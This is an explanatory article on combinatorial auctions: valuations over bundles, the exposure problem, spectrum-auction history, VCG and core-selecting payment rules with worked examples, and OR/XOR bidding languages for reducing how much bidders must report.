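# Combinatorial auctions with full revelation of valuations, and the burden of reporting them

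## What is a combinatorial auction?

A combinatorial auction is an auction of several different items at once in which bidders may bid on sets of items as well as on single ones. For instance, a mobile-phone company can offer one sum for the licences to two neighbouring cities and get either both or neither. Governments and firms have used such auctions to sell radio spectrum and to buy bus services, haulage and industrial supplies. When the auctioneer is the buyer, the bidders are suppliers, but the theory usually deals with a seller and several buyers.

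In economists' benchmark for a combinatorial auction, called direct revelation, every bidder tells the auctioneer in advance what each possible set of items is worth to it. The auctioneer then uses these reports to compute, in one step, who receives what and what each winner pays. Under the payment rule of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, a bidder can do no better than report honestly. But the reports can be very long, since two items make three sets to value and twenty items make more than a million. A good part of the research on combinatorial auctions deals with this burden and ways around it. *Introduction to Combinatorial Auctions* (Cramton, Shoham and Steinberg, 2005) places the field at the intersection of economics, operations research and computer science.

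### Items, bundles and valuations

A combinatorial auction has m items for sale and n bidders. A bundle is any set of the items. An allocation gives each bidder a bundle, possibly an empty one, and never gives the same item to two bidders. Each bidder has a valuation, a function v that assigns a sum of money v(S) to every bundle S and zero to the empty bundle. In the standard model, set out in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I* (Blumrosen and Nisan, 2005), valuations also satisfy free disposal, meaning that if bundle T contains everything in bundle S, then v(T) is at least v(S). This holds because a bidder can throw away extra items at no cost.

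Values in this model are private, meaning that each bidder knows its own and would not revise them on learning what a rival knows. This assumption fits a haulier, who knows its own trucks and depots, better than an oil company bidding for a drilling tract. As Milgrom (2020) explains in *Auction Research Evolving*, the oil is worth about the same to every company. Only the geologists' estimates differ, so a company would revise its own value if it learned a rival's estimate. The model also assumes that a bidder cares about the items it receives and not about who gets the rest. Cramton and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a bidder would have to value each of the n^m ways to allocate m items among n bidders, rather than just the 2^m bundles it could receive. With five bidders and ten items, that would mean 9,765,625 values instead of 1,024.

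A bidder who receives bundle S and pays p has utility v(S) − p. For example, a bidder who values a bundle at 8 and pays 5 for it has utility 3, and one who wins nothing and pays nothing has utility zero. The welfare of an allocation is the sum of the bidders' values for what they receive, v₁(S₁) + … + vₙ(Sₙ). Payments are not included because the seller gains whatever the bidders pay. An allocation is efficient if no other allocation has higher welfare.

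Public sellers have reason to put efficiency ahead of revenue, because the sale that raises the most money might do so by creating a monopoly. When the US Congress authorised spectrum auctions in 1993, its stated aim was efficient and intensive use of the airwaves. Revenue came second, according to the background paper for the 2020 economics prize (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020).

Bundles matter because a bundle's value often differs from the sum of its items' values. Items are complements when the bundle is worth more than that sum and substitutes when it is worth less. A left shoe and a right shoe are complements for a shopper who values each at $1 but the pair at $50. Borodin and Boutilier (2014) illustrate substitutes with a traveller who would take either a 7 a.m. or a 10 a.m. flight but has no use for both. If each seat alone is worth $100 to her, the two together are still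 worth $100. She may also regard a flight and a hotel room at her destination as complements, so a single valuation can include both complements and substitutes.

### A two-item example

In *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, Hudson and Sandholm use an example small enough to work by hand, in which two bidders compete for two items, A and B. AB stands for the pair.

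| | A | B | AB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Bidder 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The items are complements for both bidders. Bidder 1 values the pair at 8 and the items separately at 4 + 3 = 7, while bidder 2 values the pair at 9 and the items separately at 1 + 6 = 7. Under free disposal, keeping an item back never raises welfare, so the auctioneer only needs to check the four ways of allocating both items.

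| Bidder 1 gets | Bidder 2 gets | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| AB | nothing | 8 + 0 = 8 |
| nothing | AB | 0 + 9 = 9 |
| A | B | 4 + 6 = 10 |
| B | A | 3 + 1 = 4 |

The efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a welfare of 10. It splits the pair even though each bidder, considered alone, would rather keep the pair together. If bidder 2 held both items, welfare would be 9. Moving A to bidder 1 lowers bidder 2's value by 3, from 9 to 6, and raises bidder 1's by 4. Complementarity in a bidder's values therefore does not determine where the items should go.

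### Why not sell the items one by one?

A seller could avoid all this by auctioning the items one at a time, but bidders can then lose money, as McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie show in *The Greatest Auction in History*. Their example is a bidder who values each of two items at $1 and the pair at $3. This bidder would pay up to $2 for the first item if it expected to get the second for $1 or less. Suppose it wins the first at $2, and the second then turns out to be more expensive than expected. The $2 is already spent, and the second item would add $2 to the value of what the bidder holds, so it makes sense to bid up to $2 again. If the bidder wins at that price, it loses $1, because it has paid $4 for a pair worth $3. If a rival bids higher, it still loses $1, because it has paid $2 for an item worth $1 on its own.

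This is the exposure problem, in which a bidder who tries to win a bundle piece by piece risks paying more for the items it wins than they are worth to it. Bidding cautiously reduces that risk, but the items may then go to a bidder who values them less. In an example by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, one bidder will pay 2 for a pair of items and nothing for either alone, while another will pay 1 for the pair and 0.5 for each item. The efficient outcome gives the first bidder both items, for a welfare of 2. If that bidder offers only what each item is worth on its own, it offers zero, the other bidder wins both, and welfare falls to 1. An all-or-nothing bid of 2 on the pair would have avoided the risk of paying for one item without getting the other.

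Selling items one at a time also causes problems when the items are substitutes. A bidder who wants only one of two identical items must guess, while the first is being auctioned, what the second will sell for, and a bad guess can send an item to the wrong buyer. McAfee and colleagues cite Gandal's 1997 study of cable-television franchises in Israel, where selling in sequence affected revenue and arguably efficiency.

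Grouping the items into lots before the auction does not solve the problem either. Palacios-Huerta, Parkes and Steinberg (2022) observe in *Combinatorial Auctions in Practice* that bidders may want different bundles from the ones the seller chose, and different bundles from each other. In the two-item example, a seller who offered A and B only as a pair could achieve a welfare of at most 9, although 10 is possible.

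### From airport slots to spectrum

Sellers took bids on whole collections long before there was a theory of combinatorial auctions. In November 1922, an auction of 70 residential sites at Alameda, California, allowed bids on single sites as well as an "entirety bid" for all of them. Palacios-Huerta and colleagues report that the sites fetched $164,243.50 when sold singly, but that the seller accepted an entirety bid of $350,000 after an appeal.

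The usual starting point for the research literature is a 1982 paper by Stephen Rassenti, Vernon Smith and Robert Bulfin on runway slots at congested airports. An airline that buys a take-off slot also needs a landing slot at the destination, and perhaps slots at airports in between, and any one of them may be useless without the others. Rassenti, Smith and Bulfin proposed that airlines submit sealed bids on combinations of slots that fitted their flights. They wrote the auctioneer's task as an integer program, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables, which here mark each bid as accepted or rejected, and supplied an algorithm to find the allocation and set prices. A Dr Jackson had already proposed a scheme for radio spectrum in 1976. Early drafts of the survey by de Vries and Vohra (2000), in *Combinatorial Auctions*, described the 1982 proposal as the first until Jackson told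 them about his.

Spectrum also made the problem urgent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, had for years awarded licences through hearings and then through lotteries, which drew nearly 400,000 applications for cellular licences. The 1993 law let it hold auctions instead, and the first began in July 1994. Thousands of licences were to follow, covering different regions and frequency bands, and a phone company with customers who travel will pay more for adjoining regions than for scattered ones. The FCC therefore had to consider whether to accept bids on combinations of licences. *Selling Spectrum Rights*, by McMillan (1994), whom the FCC had hired as its adviser, lists this among several questions that were still open.

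The FCC chose a simultaneous multiple-round auction rather than a combinatorial one. Milgrom and Robert Wilson had proposed one version of this design, and Preston McAfee another. All the licences are open for bidding together, bidders raise their offers round by round, and the sale closes when nobody wants to bid higher. Seeing the prices of all the licences at once helps a bidder judge whether it can afford a bundle. But each bid still names a single licence, so a bidder can win only part of the bundle it wanted.

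The early sales raised some $20 billion, twice the forecast, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, and regulators in many countries copied the format. Exposure therefore does not ruin every item-by-item sale, though revenue is weak evidence that the licences went to the right firms. Several of the economists behind the design thought it had limits that no adjustment would remove. In *Package Bidding for Spectrum Licenses*, Cramton, McMillan and colleagues argue that any auction that assigns and prices licences individually gives bidders who want more than one an incentive to bid strategically. Laboratory experiments also favoured package bidding. In *Mutually Destructive Bidding*, Bykowsky, Cull and Ledyard (2000) found that a well-designed combinatorial auction beat an item-by-item one on both efficiency and revenue, at least where the bundles that bidders wanted were not too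 hard to fit together.

The FCC's decision to auction spectrum quickly turned combinatorial auctions from a fringe subject into an active area of research. Milgrom recalls that nearly all earlier theory concerned single items or items that were substitutes. Complements raised computational questions that economists had rarely faced, and researchers in other fields took them up. For example, Rothkopf, Pekeč and Harstad (1998), in *Computationally Manageable Combinational Auctions*, asked which combinations a seller could permit and still be sure of computing the best set of compatible bids. Spectrum auctions first allowed bids on bundles in 2001.

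### How fast the bundles multiply

One obstacle in 1994 was that nobody could expect a bidder to name a price for every subset of a long list of licences. Each of the m items can be in or out of a bundle, so there are 2^m possible bundles, or 2^m − 1 without the empty one. Each additional item doubles the count. The right-hand column below shows how long a bidder would need to value every bundle at a rate of one per second without a break.

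| Items (m) | Non-empty bundles | Time at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | 34 years |
| 40 | 1,099,511,627,775 | about 35,000 years |

Valuing one combination can take much longer than a second, since a phone company, for example, may have to plan a network around a combination of licences to value it. With n bidders and m items, full revelation requires n(2^m − 1) numbers in total. That is six in the two-item example and more than ten million for ten bidders and twenty items.

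An auctioneer who cannot collect a bidder's values for all bundles can ask for some of them, and two kinds of question are most common in the literature. A value query asks a bidder what a particular bundle is worth to it. For example, bidder 1 answers 8 when asked about AB. A bidder who has answered a value query for every bundle has revealed its whole valuation, so direct revelation amounts to asking every value query at once.

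A demand query names prices and asks which bundle S the bidder would buy, meaning the one that maximizes v(S) minus its price. Here a bundle's price is the sum of its items' prices. Suppose A costs 2 and B costs 5. Bidder 1 would gain 4 − 2 = 2 from A and 8 − 7 = 1 from the pair, and would lose 2 on B alone, so it answers A. Bidder 2 would gain 1 from B and 9 − 7 = 2 from the pair, so it answers AB. The reply is a bundle rather than a number. This reply is short, but a bidder with no shortcut must compare every bundle to find it. Blumrosen and Nisan also study demand queries that price each bundle separately, which allows more complicated offers but can make the question exponentially long.

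An auctioneer with only part of the information may be unable to achieve full efficiency. A procedure is a c-approximation if it always achieves at least 1/c of the maximum welfare. With c = 1 it is always efficient; with c = 2 it may lose up to half. One simple procedure asks each bidder only one value query, for the complete set of items, and gives everything to the bidder who reports the highest value. In the two-item example, bidder 2 wins with a value of 9, close to the maximum welfare of 10, but the procedure guarantees much less in general. By free disposal, no winner in the efficient allocation values its bundle more than the complete set, so none values its bundle above the highest value reported. The maximum welfare with n bidders is therefore at most n times that value, which makes the procedure an n-approximation. It always achieves at least half the maximum welfare with two bidders,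 but may achieve only a fiftieth with fifty.

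## How does full revelation produce an allocation and prices?

An auctioneer who knows every bidder's value for every bundle can compute the efficient allocation exactly. But bidders decide what to report, and the payment rule influences that decision. Bidders have a reason to understate their values if winners pay what they bid, and to exaggerate them if winners pay nothing. The VCG auction's payment rule removes both incentives. William Vickrey devised it in 1961 for a single item and for several identical items, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves generalized it in the early 1970s.

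### The VCG auction step by step

Each bidder first submits a sealed report of its value for every bundle. The auctioneer treats the reports as true and finds the allocation with the highest total reported value, W. Then, for each winner i, the auctioneer finds the highest total that the other bidders could have reached if i had stayed away, W₋ᵢ. A bidder i that wins bundle Sᵢ pays

pᵢ = W₋ᵢ − (W − vᵢ(Sᵢ)).

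The term in brackets is the value that the other bidders get in the chosen allocation. Bidder i therefore pays the value that the others lose because i takes part, which is zero if i wins nothing.

In the two-item example, the efficient allocation gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, and W is 10. Without bidder 1, bidder 2 would get both items, which it values at 9, instead of just B, which it values at 6, so bidder 1 pays 9 − 6 = 3. Without bidder 2, bidder 1 would get both items, which it values at 8, instead of just A, which it values at 4, so bidder 2 pays 8 − 4 = 4. The seller collects 7 in total.

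Bidder 1's utility is 4 − 3 = 1, and bidder 2's is 6 − 4 = 2. These are the amounts by which each bidder's presence raises welfare, from 9 to 10 and from 8 to 10. Under the formula, an honest bidder's utility, vᵢ(Sᵢ) − pᵢ, always equals W − W₋ᵢ. An extra bidder cannot lower the maximum welfare, so an honest bidder never loses money.

With a single item, the rule reduces to Vickrey's second-price auction. If the two highest bids are 10 and 8, the highest bidder wins and pays 8.

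### Why honest reporting is a dominant strategy

A bidder's own report affects which bundle it wins, but not the price of any given bundle. In effect, the other bidders' reports produce a price list, and the auctioneer picks from the list on the bidder's behalf. Bidder 1 faces these prices:

| Bundle | Price to bidder 1 | Bidder 1's value | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9 − 9 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
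| A | 9 − 6 = 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 9 − 1 = 8 | 3 | −5 |
| AB | 9 − 0 = 9 | 8 | −1 |

An honest report gets bidder 1 its best outcome in the table, which is to win A. If it claimed the pair was worth 12, it would win the pair for 9 and lose 1. If it reported only 2 for A, bidder 2 would win everything and bidder 1 would give up a utility of 1.

The general proof works the same way. Fix the other bidders' reports. For any allocation, let O be the total reported value of what the others receive. Bidder i pays W₋ᵢ − O, so its utility is vᵢ(Sᵢ) + O − W₋ᵢ, where vᵢ is its true valuation. Bidder i cannot change W₋ᵢ, which depends only on the others' reports, so it wants the allocation with the highest vᵢ(Sᵢ) + O. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises i's reported value plus O. If i reports honestly, the auctioneer therefore maximises vᵢ(Sᵢ) + O, and no false report can lead to an allocation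 that i prefers. This holds whatever the others report, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

Because honesty is a dominant strategy in the VCG auction, bidders don't need to spend money studying their rivals. In *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, Ausubel and Milgrom consider such spending pure waste because it isn't needed to find the efficient allocation. They also restate a theorem of Holmström's that, under weak assumptions, the VCG auction is the only direct-revelation auction that is always efficient, makes honesty a dominant strategy and involves no payments by or to losers. A seller who wants different prices must therefore give up at least one of these properties.

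The proof relies on private values and on bidders who can afford to bid what a bundle is worth to them. Ausubel and Milgrom show that a bidder with a limited budget may have no dominant strategy. In their example, a firm values each of two licences at $1 billion and the pair at $2 billion, but can bid no more than $1.2 billion. Two rivals each want one licence. The first bids $0.8 billion, and the second will bid either $1.1 billion or nothing. If the firm could bid its true values, it would win one licence or both, depending on the second rival, and would pay $0.8 billion either way, which is within its budget. With its bid for the pair capped at $1.2 billion, the firm has to choose its bid for a single licence strategically. If the second rival bids nothing, the firm must bid less than $0.4 billion for a single licence to win both. If the second rival bids $1.1 billion, the firm must bid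 more than $0.8 billion for a single licence to win one. Its best bid therefore depends on what the second rival does.

### The revelation principle

The revelation principle gives economists a general reason to concentrate on direct revelation. It holds that if an auction with any number of rounds produces certain outcomes when bidders follow dominant strategies, then some direct-revelation auction produces the same outcomes and payments and makes honesty a dominant strategy. Shah credits this version to Gibbard (1973) in lecture notes. Later in the 1970s, several economists extended it to bidders with beliefs about one another's values.

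Nisan gives a proof by simulation in an introduction to mechanism design for computer scientists. The auctioneer asks each bidder for its valuation, works out what a bidder with that valuation would do in the original auction, and does it on the bidder's behalf. If a bidder could gain by reporting a false valuation, it could also have gained in the original auction by acting as if it had that valuation. That is impossible, because its strategy there was already the best available. Nisan derives the same result for auctions that reach their outcomes in an ex post equilibrium, where each bidder's strategy is best whatever the valuations, as long as the others follow their own equilibrium strategies.

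The principle lets an economist studying which outcomes are possible consider only direct auctions, but it leaves out the work of finding and sending a whole valuation. *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (Parkes, 2006) gives an example in which three bidders value a single item at 10, 8 and 6. In an ascending auction, the first two can bid the price up to just above 8, where the second drops out. The third bidder never has to bid, and nobody learns that the winner would have paid 10. A direct auction reaches the same result but requires all three bidders to report their values.

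The saving is trivial with one item but can be large with many bundles. In *Bundling Equilibrium in Combinatorial Auctions*, Holzman, Kfir-Dahav and colleagues (2001) point out that two auctions that economists consider equivalent can be quite different to computer scientists, who count the messages. *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* (2004) proves that a multi-step procedure can reduce communication and computation from exponential to linear. In *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation*, Larson and Sandholm study bidders who must first work out their own preferences. These bidders have to decide what to investigate as well as what to report, and the standard model leaves out the decision about what to investigate.

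### Why the report must be complete

In the two-item example, the final allocation uses only two of the six values, bidder 1's 4 for A and bidder 2's 6 for B. The auctioneer still needs the other four, because it can only recognise the best allocation by comparing it with the rest, and it can't compare an allocation whose values are missing.

Suppose bidder 1 omits its bid on A alone. The auctioneer counts the missing value as zero, so giving A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2 appears to be worth only 6. Giving both items to bidder 2 is worth 9, so bidder 2 wins the pair, and welfare falls from 10 to 9. Bidder 2 pays 8, which is bidder 1's value for the pair. Each bidder is worse off by 1, while the seller's revenue rises from 7 to 8.

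Losing bids also matter because they determine what the winners pay. Bidder 1's bid of 8 for the pair loses, but it sets bidder 2's payment. If bidder 1 left it out, the auctioneer could infer from free disposal only that bidder 1 valued the pair at 4 or more, since it values A at 4. The allocation would stay the same, but bidder 2 would pay 4 − 4 = 0 instead of 4, and the seller would lose more than half of its revenue. Bidder 1 would lose nothing, because it would still get A for 3.

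In the example, bidder 1's value of 3 for B affects neither the allocation nor the payments, but bidder 1 cannot know this in advance. If bidder 2 valued A at 8 instead of 1, the efficient allocation would give B to bidder 1 and A to bidder 2, for a total welfare of 3 + 8 = 11. Which of a bidder's values matter depends on the other bidders' values, which bidders in a sealed-bid auction don't see before reporting their own. Parkes concludes that any efficient sealed-bid auction requires bidders to determine and report a value for every feasible bundle.

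Bidders may nevertheless leave bundles out, and one bidder's omissions can remove another's reason to bid on more bundles. Suppose both bidders in the example bid only on the pair. Bidder 2 wins it for 8. Bidder 1 would gain nothing by adding a bid on A, because bidder 2 has made no bid on B that could be combined with it. Likewise, bidder 2 would gain nothing by adding a bid on B. Holzman and colleagues call this a bundling equilibrium and identify the families of bundles that support one. If a family contains a bundle, it must also contain the set of all remaining items, and it must contain the union of any two of its bundles that do not overlap. In the example, each bidder reports one number instead of three, but welfare falls from 10 to 9 and the seller's revenue rises from 7 to 8. The dominant-strategy proof does not guarantee that shorter reports lead to an efficient allocation.

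### Low revenue and manipulation

Sellers have rarely used the VCG auction for collections of different items, even where full reports are feasible. Ausubel and Milgrom argue that complexity cannot fully explain this, since buyers have run other combinatorial auctions for Chilean school milk and London bus routes. They blame four weaknesses in the VCG payments.

Two items are for sale. Bidder 1 wants only the pair and values it at 2. Bidders 2 and 3 each want just one item and value either at 2. The efficient allocation gives one item each to bidders 2 and 3, for a welfare of 4. Without bidder 2, the others could achieve a welfare of at most 2, whether bidder 1 takes the pair or bidder 3 takes an item. With bidder 2 present, bidder 3 still gets an item worth 2, so bidder 2 pays 2 − 2 = 0. Bidder 3 also pays 0 by the same calculation, so the seller gives away both items although bidder 1 offered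 2 for them. If the seller had offered the pair as one indivisible lot, all three bidders would have been willing to pay 2 for it.

The second weakness is that revenue can fall when a bidder joins. If bidder 3 had stayed away, either of the other two would have had to pay 2 to win. Bidder 3's arrival lowers revenue from 2 to zero. Revenue would fall by the same amount if bidder 3 raised its bid from zero to 2. A seller who sees this has a motive to disqualify bidder 3. Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, note that sellers often have the opportunity, because they commonly finish checking bidders' qualifications after the bids are in.

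Losing bidders can also collude. If bidders 2 and 3 value an item at only 0.5 each, bidder 1 should now win the pair, since bidder 1's value of 2 is more than 0.5 + 0.5. But if bidders 2 and 3 both bid 2, the auctioneer receives the same reports as before and gives each of them an item for nothing. Welfare falls from 2 to 1. Both must overbid for this to work, because if only bidder 2 bid 2, it would win an item but pay 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 for it.

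The fourth weakness is that one bidder can do this alone by pretending to be two. A bidder who values each item at 0.5 and the pair at 1 should lose to bidder 1. If it registers under two names and bids 2 for a single item under each, it wins both items for nothing. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara first studied such false-name bids in internet auctions, where identities are hard to check. The opportunity also exists in other auctions. According to Day and Milgrom, several of the largest bidders in American spectrum auctions, including AT&T and T-Mobile, have at times had contracts with or financial stakes in more than one bidder in the same auction.

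Some winners in the FCC's incentive auction, which ended in 2017 and used a VCG rule, paid nothing for certain packages despite competitive bids from losers. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (Prasad, Balcan and Sandholm, 2025) cites a review of the auction for this result.

Other objections are about fairness and privacy. Suppose two bidders each bid 12 for one of two identical items, and for the pair the first bids 13 and the second bids 20. Each wins one item, but the first pays 20 − 12 = 8 and the second pays 13 − 12 = 1. Bidders may also hesitate to reveal their highest price to someone who could use it against them later, and the public may object when it learns how much more a winner would have paid. Ausubel and Milgrom consider privacy less fundamental than the four weaknesses, because encryption can let people verify the outcome without seeing the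 bids.

All four weaknesses disappear if the items are substitutes for every bidder. The exact condition is that when only some items' prices rise, a bidder still wants every other item it wanted before. This holds in the example if bidder 1 instead values each item at 1 and the pair at 2. Without bidder 2, bidder 3 would take one item and bidder 1 the other, for a total value of 3. Bidder 2 now pays 3 − 2 = 1, as does bidder 3, and the seller collects 2. With substitutes, each bidder adds less to welfare as more bidders take part, so competition reduces the bidders' utilities and raises the payments, as it does with a single item.

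Ausubel and Milgrom prove that if even one bidder's valuation violates the condition, there are values for the other bidders that produce all four weaknesses, even if each of those others values a bundle at exactly the sum of its items. The weaknesses do not always appear when the condition fails. In the first two-item example, the items are complements for both bidders, yet the seller collects 7 and no one could reasonably object to the prices. But the weaknesses remain possible unless the auctioneer can rule out complements, which are the main reason for accepting bids on bundles.

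### Core-selecting payments

The most widely used remedy keeps the rule for choosing the allocation but raises the payments. It is named after the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of bidders could offer the seller a different deal that makes the seller and everyone in the group better off. The zero-revenue outcome is not in the core, because bidder 1 could offer the seller 1 for the pair and both would gain.

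Prasad and colleagues describe core payments as VCG prices for groups. The VCG rule makes each winner pay for the loss it causes the others. A core-selecting rule also requires every set of winners to pay, in total, at least the loss the set causes everyone else, while no winner pays more than its bid. In the zero-revenue example, bidders 2 and 3 together deprive bidder 1 of a pair worth 2, so their payments must total at least 2.

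Many pairs of payments satisfy this requirement, such as 2 and 0, or 1 and 1. Charging all winners their full bids also satisfies it, as *The Cost of Simple Bidding in Combinatorial Auctions* (2020) points out. A popular choice is the VCG-nearest rule, which picks the payments closest to the VCG payments from among the core payments with the lowest total. Here, bidders 2 and 3 each pay 1 under this rule.

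A larger example, which Prasad and colleagues adapt from Day and Cramton, has three items and ten bidders. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 each bid 20 for a different item and win. The losing bids are 10 for each single item, 28, 26 and 23 for the three pairs, and 41 for all three items. The VCG payments are 10 each, for a total of 30, which is less than the losing bid of 41 for all three items. The VCG-nearest payments are 14, 14 and 13, which add up to 41. Bidders 1 and 2 together pay 28, which equals the losing bid for their two items.

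Core-selecting payments depend on more of the losing bids than VCG payments do. If the bidder who offered 41 had not reported that offer, the VCG payments would have stayed at 10 each, but the lowest total payment in the core would have dropped to 38.5. A seller who uses a core-selecting rule therefore has at least as much reason to want complete reports as one who uses VCG.

Under this rule, honest reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. In the zero-revenue example with the VCG-nearest rule, if bidder 2 reports 1 instead of 2 and bidder 3 stays honest, bidder 2 still wins, and its payment drops from 1 to 0.5. Bidder 3 has the same incentive to underreport. If both report 0.9, their bids add up to 1.8, so bidder 1 wins the pair with its bid of 2, and welfare falls from 4 to 2. The auctioneer chooses the best allocation and core payments for the reported values, but these are not necessarily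 the best allocation and core payments for the true values.

In an efficient auction where losers pay nothing, only VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy. A core-selecting auction therefore cannot make honesty a dominant strategy when the VCG payments lie outside the core. Prasad and colleagues show that an auctioneer who knows something about the bidders in advance, such as a minimum value for a particular bundle, can sometimes avoid this conflict by charging more than the VCG prices without giving anyone a reason to lie.

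Day and Milgrom prove that under any core-selecting rule, a bidder who misreports can get at most the utility it would have had in the VCG auction. The most it can gain by misreporting is therefore the difference between its core payment and its VCG payment. Choosing the lowest total payment in the core minimizes the sum of these gains. When the VCG payments are in the core, a rule that does this charges them, and honest reporting is an ex post equilibrium. The VCG payments are always in the core when the goods are substitutes, but Parkes reports experiments in which they often fell outside it in realistic settings.

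Researchers still disagree about how much the remaining temptation to misreport matters. Erdil and Klemperer, in *A New Payment Rule for Core Selecting Package Auctions*, argue that under the rules then in use, bidders could often profit from small misreports at almost no risk. Under the VCG-nearest rule, a winner can even pay less by bidding more. *Non-decreasing Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022) gives an example with eleven bidders and six items in which a winner who raises his bid pays 36/12 instead of 37/12. Core selection also does not fully solve the problem of falling revenue. Day and Milgrom had argued that the lowest core revenue never falls when bids rise, but *Core-selecting package auctions* (2010), a comment on their paper, proves that with three or more items no core-selecting rule guarantees this for all valuations.

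Theorists who model strategic bidding disagree about the overall effect. Goeree and Lien found that payments in the core for the reported values can be further from the true core than VCG payments. *A core-selecting auction for portfolio's packages* (2022) notes that Ausubel and Baranov found the reverse when bidders' values tend to rise and fall together. Such studies have mostly covered auctions with fewer than ten items and ten bidders, so they are weak evidence about a national spectrum sale. Australia, Canada, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and several other countries have nevertheless sold spectrum through core-selecting auctions, for many billions of dollars in all.

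None of this shortens the bidders' reports, because the payment problems and the reporting burden are independent. In the zero-revenue example, there are only two items and each bidder reports three numbers, yet the VCG payments still fail. If the items are substitutes for every bidder, the VCG payments work well, but each bidder still has to report a value for every bundle under direct revelation. Day and Milgrom treat communication as a separate problem, which an auctioneer might address using knowledge of the market, such as the fact that landing rights at an airport between 2:00 and 2:15 are worth about as much as those between 2:15 and 2:30. They recommend core-selecting auctions as a practical alternative to VCG only if the communication problem can be solved.

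## What must a bidder report, and can it be shortened?

A full report contains 31 values for five items and more than a billion for thirty, but a bidder whose values follow a pattern can describe the pattern instead of listing every value. Auction designers have invented several formats, called bidding languages, for this purpose. How much a bidding language helps depends on which part of reporting is difficult.

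### Three costs of a full report

*Partial-revelation VCG mechanism for combinatorial auctions* (Conen and Sandholm, 2002) gives three separate reasons why bidders may not want to bid on every bundle: they have to work out their values, send them, and disclose them to someone else.

Working out the value of a single bundle can take a lot of work. A haulier bidding for delivery contracts must solve a hard optimisation problem for each bundle of contracts to find the cheapest way to serve it with its trucks. If each bundle took an hour, valuing every bundle of ten contracts would take about six months of full-time work, and with twenty contracts it would take about 500 years.

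Sending the values is easy by comparison, at least between computers. At eight bytes per value, a full report takes up about 8 megabytes for twenty items and 8.6 gigabytes for thirty. Transmission becomes a serious obstacle only at around forty items, when the report reaches nearly 9 terabytes. A person typing bids into a form can handle far fewer items.

Even a short report can harm the bidder who makes it. The auctioneer may use it in later dealings, and in finance, a fund that reveals which shares it wants to trade may find that the price moves against it. Hwang (2026), in *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets*, simulates a platform that matches large investors' trades, and compares naming the exact securities in a portfolio with describing much of the portfolio by its exposure to common risk factors. Exact descriptions give higher welfare when disclosure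 costs little, but the vaguer ones do better once that cost is high enough.

Reducing one of these burdens may leave the others unchanged. A bidder who reports prices for twenty items and says that any bundle is worth the sum of its items' prices sends a short message, but still discloses the values of all 1,048,575 bundles.

### OR bids and XOR bids

Most bidding languages are built from simple bids, each of which offers a price p for any bundle that contains a given set of items S and nothing for other bundles. Nisan, in *Bidding and Allocation in Combinatorial Auctions*, calls this an atomic bid and measures the length of a report by the number of atomic bids in it. Languages differ in how they let bidders combine atomic bids.

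With OR bids, any number of a bidder's bids can win as long as they don't overlap. The bidder's offer for a bundle is therefore the highest total it has bid on non-overlapping parts of that bundle. In the two-item example, bidder 1 values A at 4, B at 3 and the pair at 8, and can report these values with three OR bids. If it wins both items, its offer is 8, because the bid on the pair is more than 4 + 3 = 7.

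OR bids are very compact for an additive valuation, in which each bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. The bidder makes one bid per item, so twenty items need twenty bids.

But OR bids cannot express substitutes. Suppose a traveller would pay $100 for a seat on either of two flights but has no use for both. If she makes an OR bid of $100 on each seat, she may win both and owe $200. Adding a bid of $100 on the pair doesn't help, because the auctioneer would still use the higher total of $200 from her separate bids. Nisan notes that OR bids can express all valuations without substitutes and no others.

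With XOR bids, at most one of a bidder's bids can win. The traveller makes an XOR bid of $100 on each seat and gets at most one seat. XOR bids can express every valuation, since a bidder can list every bundle with its value.

The drawback of XOR is that the list of bids can be long, because a bidder can leave out a bundle only if some smaller bundle inside it is worth just as much. In an additive valuation where every item has some value, each bundle is worth more than any smaller bundle inside it, so the bidder must list all 2^m − 1 bundles. For twenty items, that means 1,048,575 XOR bids instead of twenty OR bids. Endriss (2009), in *Bidding Languages*, concludes that XOR is more expressive than OR but much less succinct for many natural valuations.

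### Combining the two

A bidder can get some of the advantages of both languages by nesting one inside the other. In an OR-of-XORs report, the bidder submits several groups of bids. At most one bid from each group can win, but bids from different groups can win together.

This suits a buyer for whom each further item is worth less than the last. Most of microeconomic theory describes consumers this way, according to Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan (2002) in *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities*. Suppose three similar machines are for sale, and a factory would pay 5 for one, 3 more for a second and 2 more for a third. It makes three groups of bids, offering 5 for any one machine in the first group, 3 in the second and 2 in the third. If the factory wins two machines, the auctioneer counts one towards the first group and one towards the second, for an offer of 8. This takes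 nine bids, one per machine in each group, while XOR needs only seven for three items. But the number of bids grows only with the square of the number of items. With twenty machines the factory needs 400 bids, while XOR needs more than a million.

The method works only because the values decline. If the second machine were worth more than the first, the auctioneer would count a single machine towards the group with the higher value, and the factory would bid too much for it.

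The reverse nesting, XOR-of-ORs, lets a bidder make several lists of OR bids, only one of which can win. In Nisan's example, items are red or blue and the bidder can use only one colour. In a spectrum auction, the colours could be two frequency bands with ten licences each, and the bidder a company whose equipment works in one band at a time. Each licence in the band it uses is worth 1 to the company, and licences in the other band add nothing. The company makes one list of ten OR bids for each band, or twenty bids in total.

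OR-of-XORs would need 2,046 bids for the same valuation. If a bid on the first band and a bid on the second were in different groups, both could win, and the company would offer their sum. Every bid on one band must therefore be in the same group as every bid on the other, so all the bids form a single XOR list. That list must include every non-empty set of licences within either band, and each band has 1,023 such sets.

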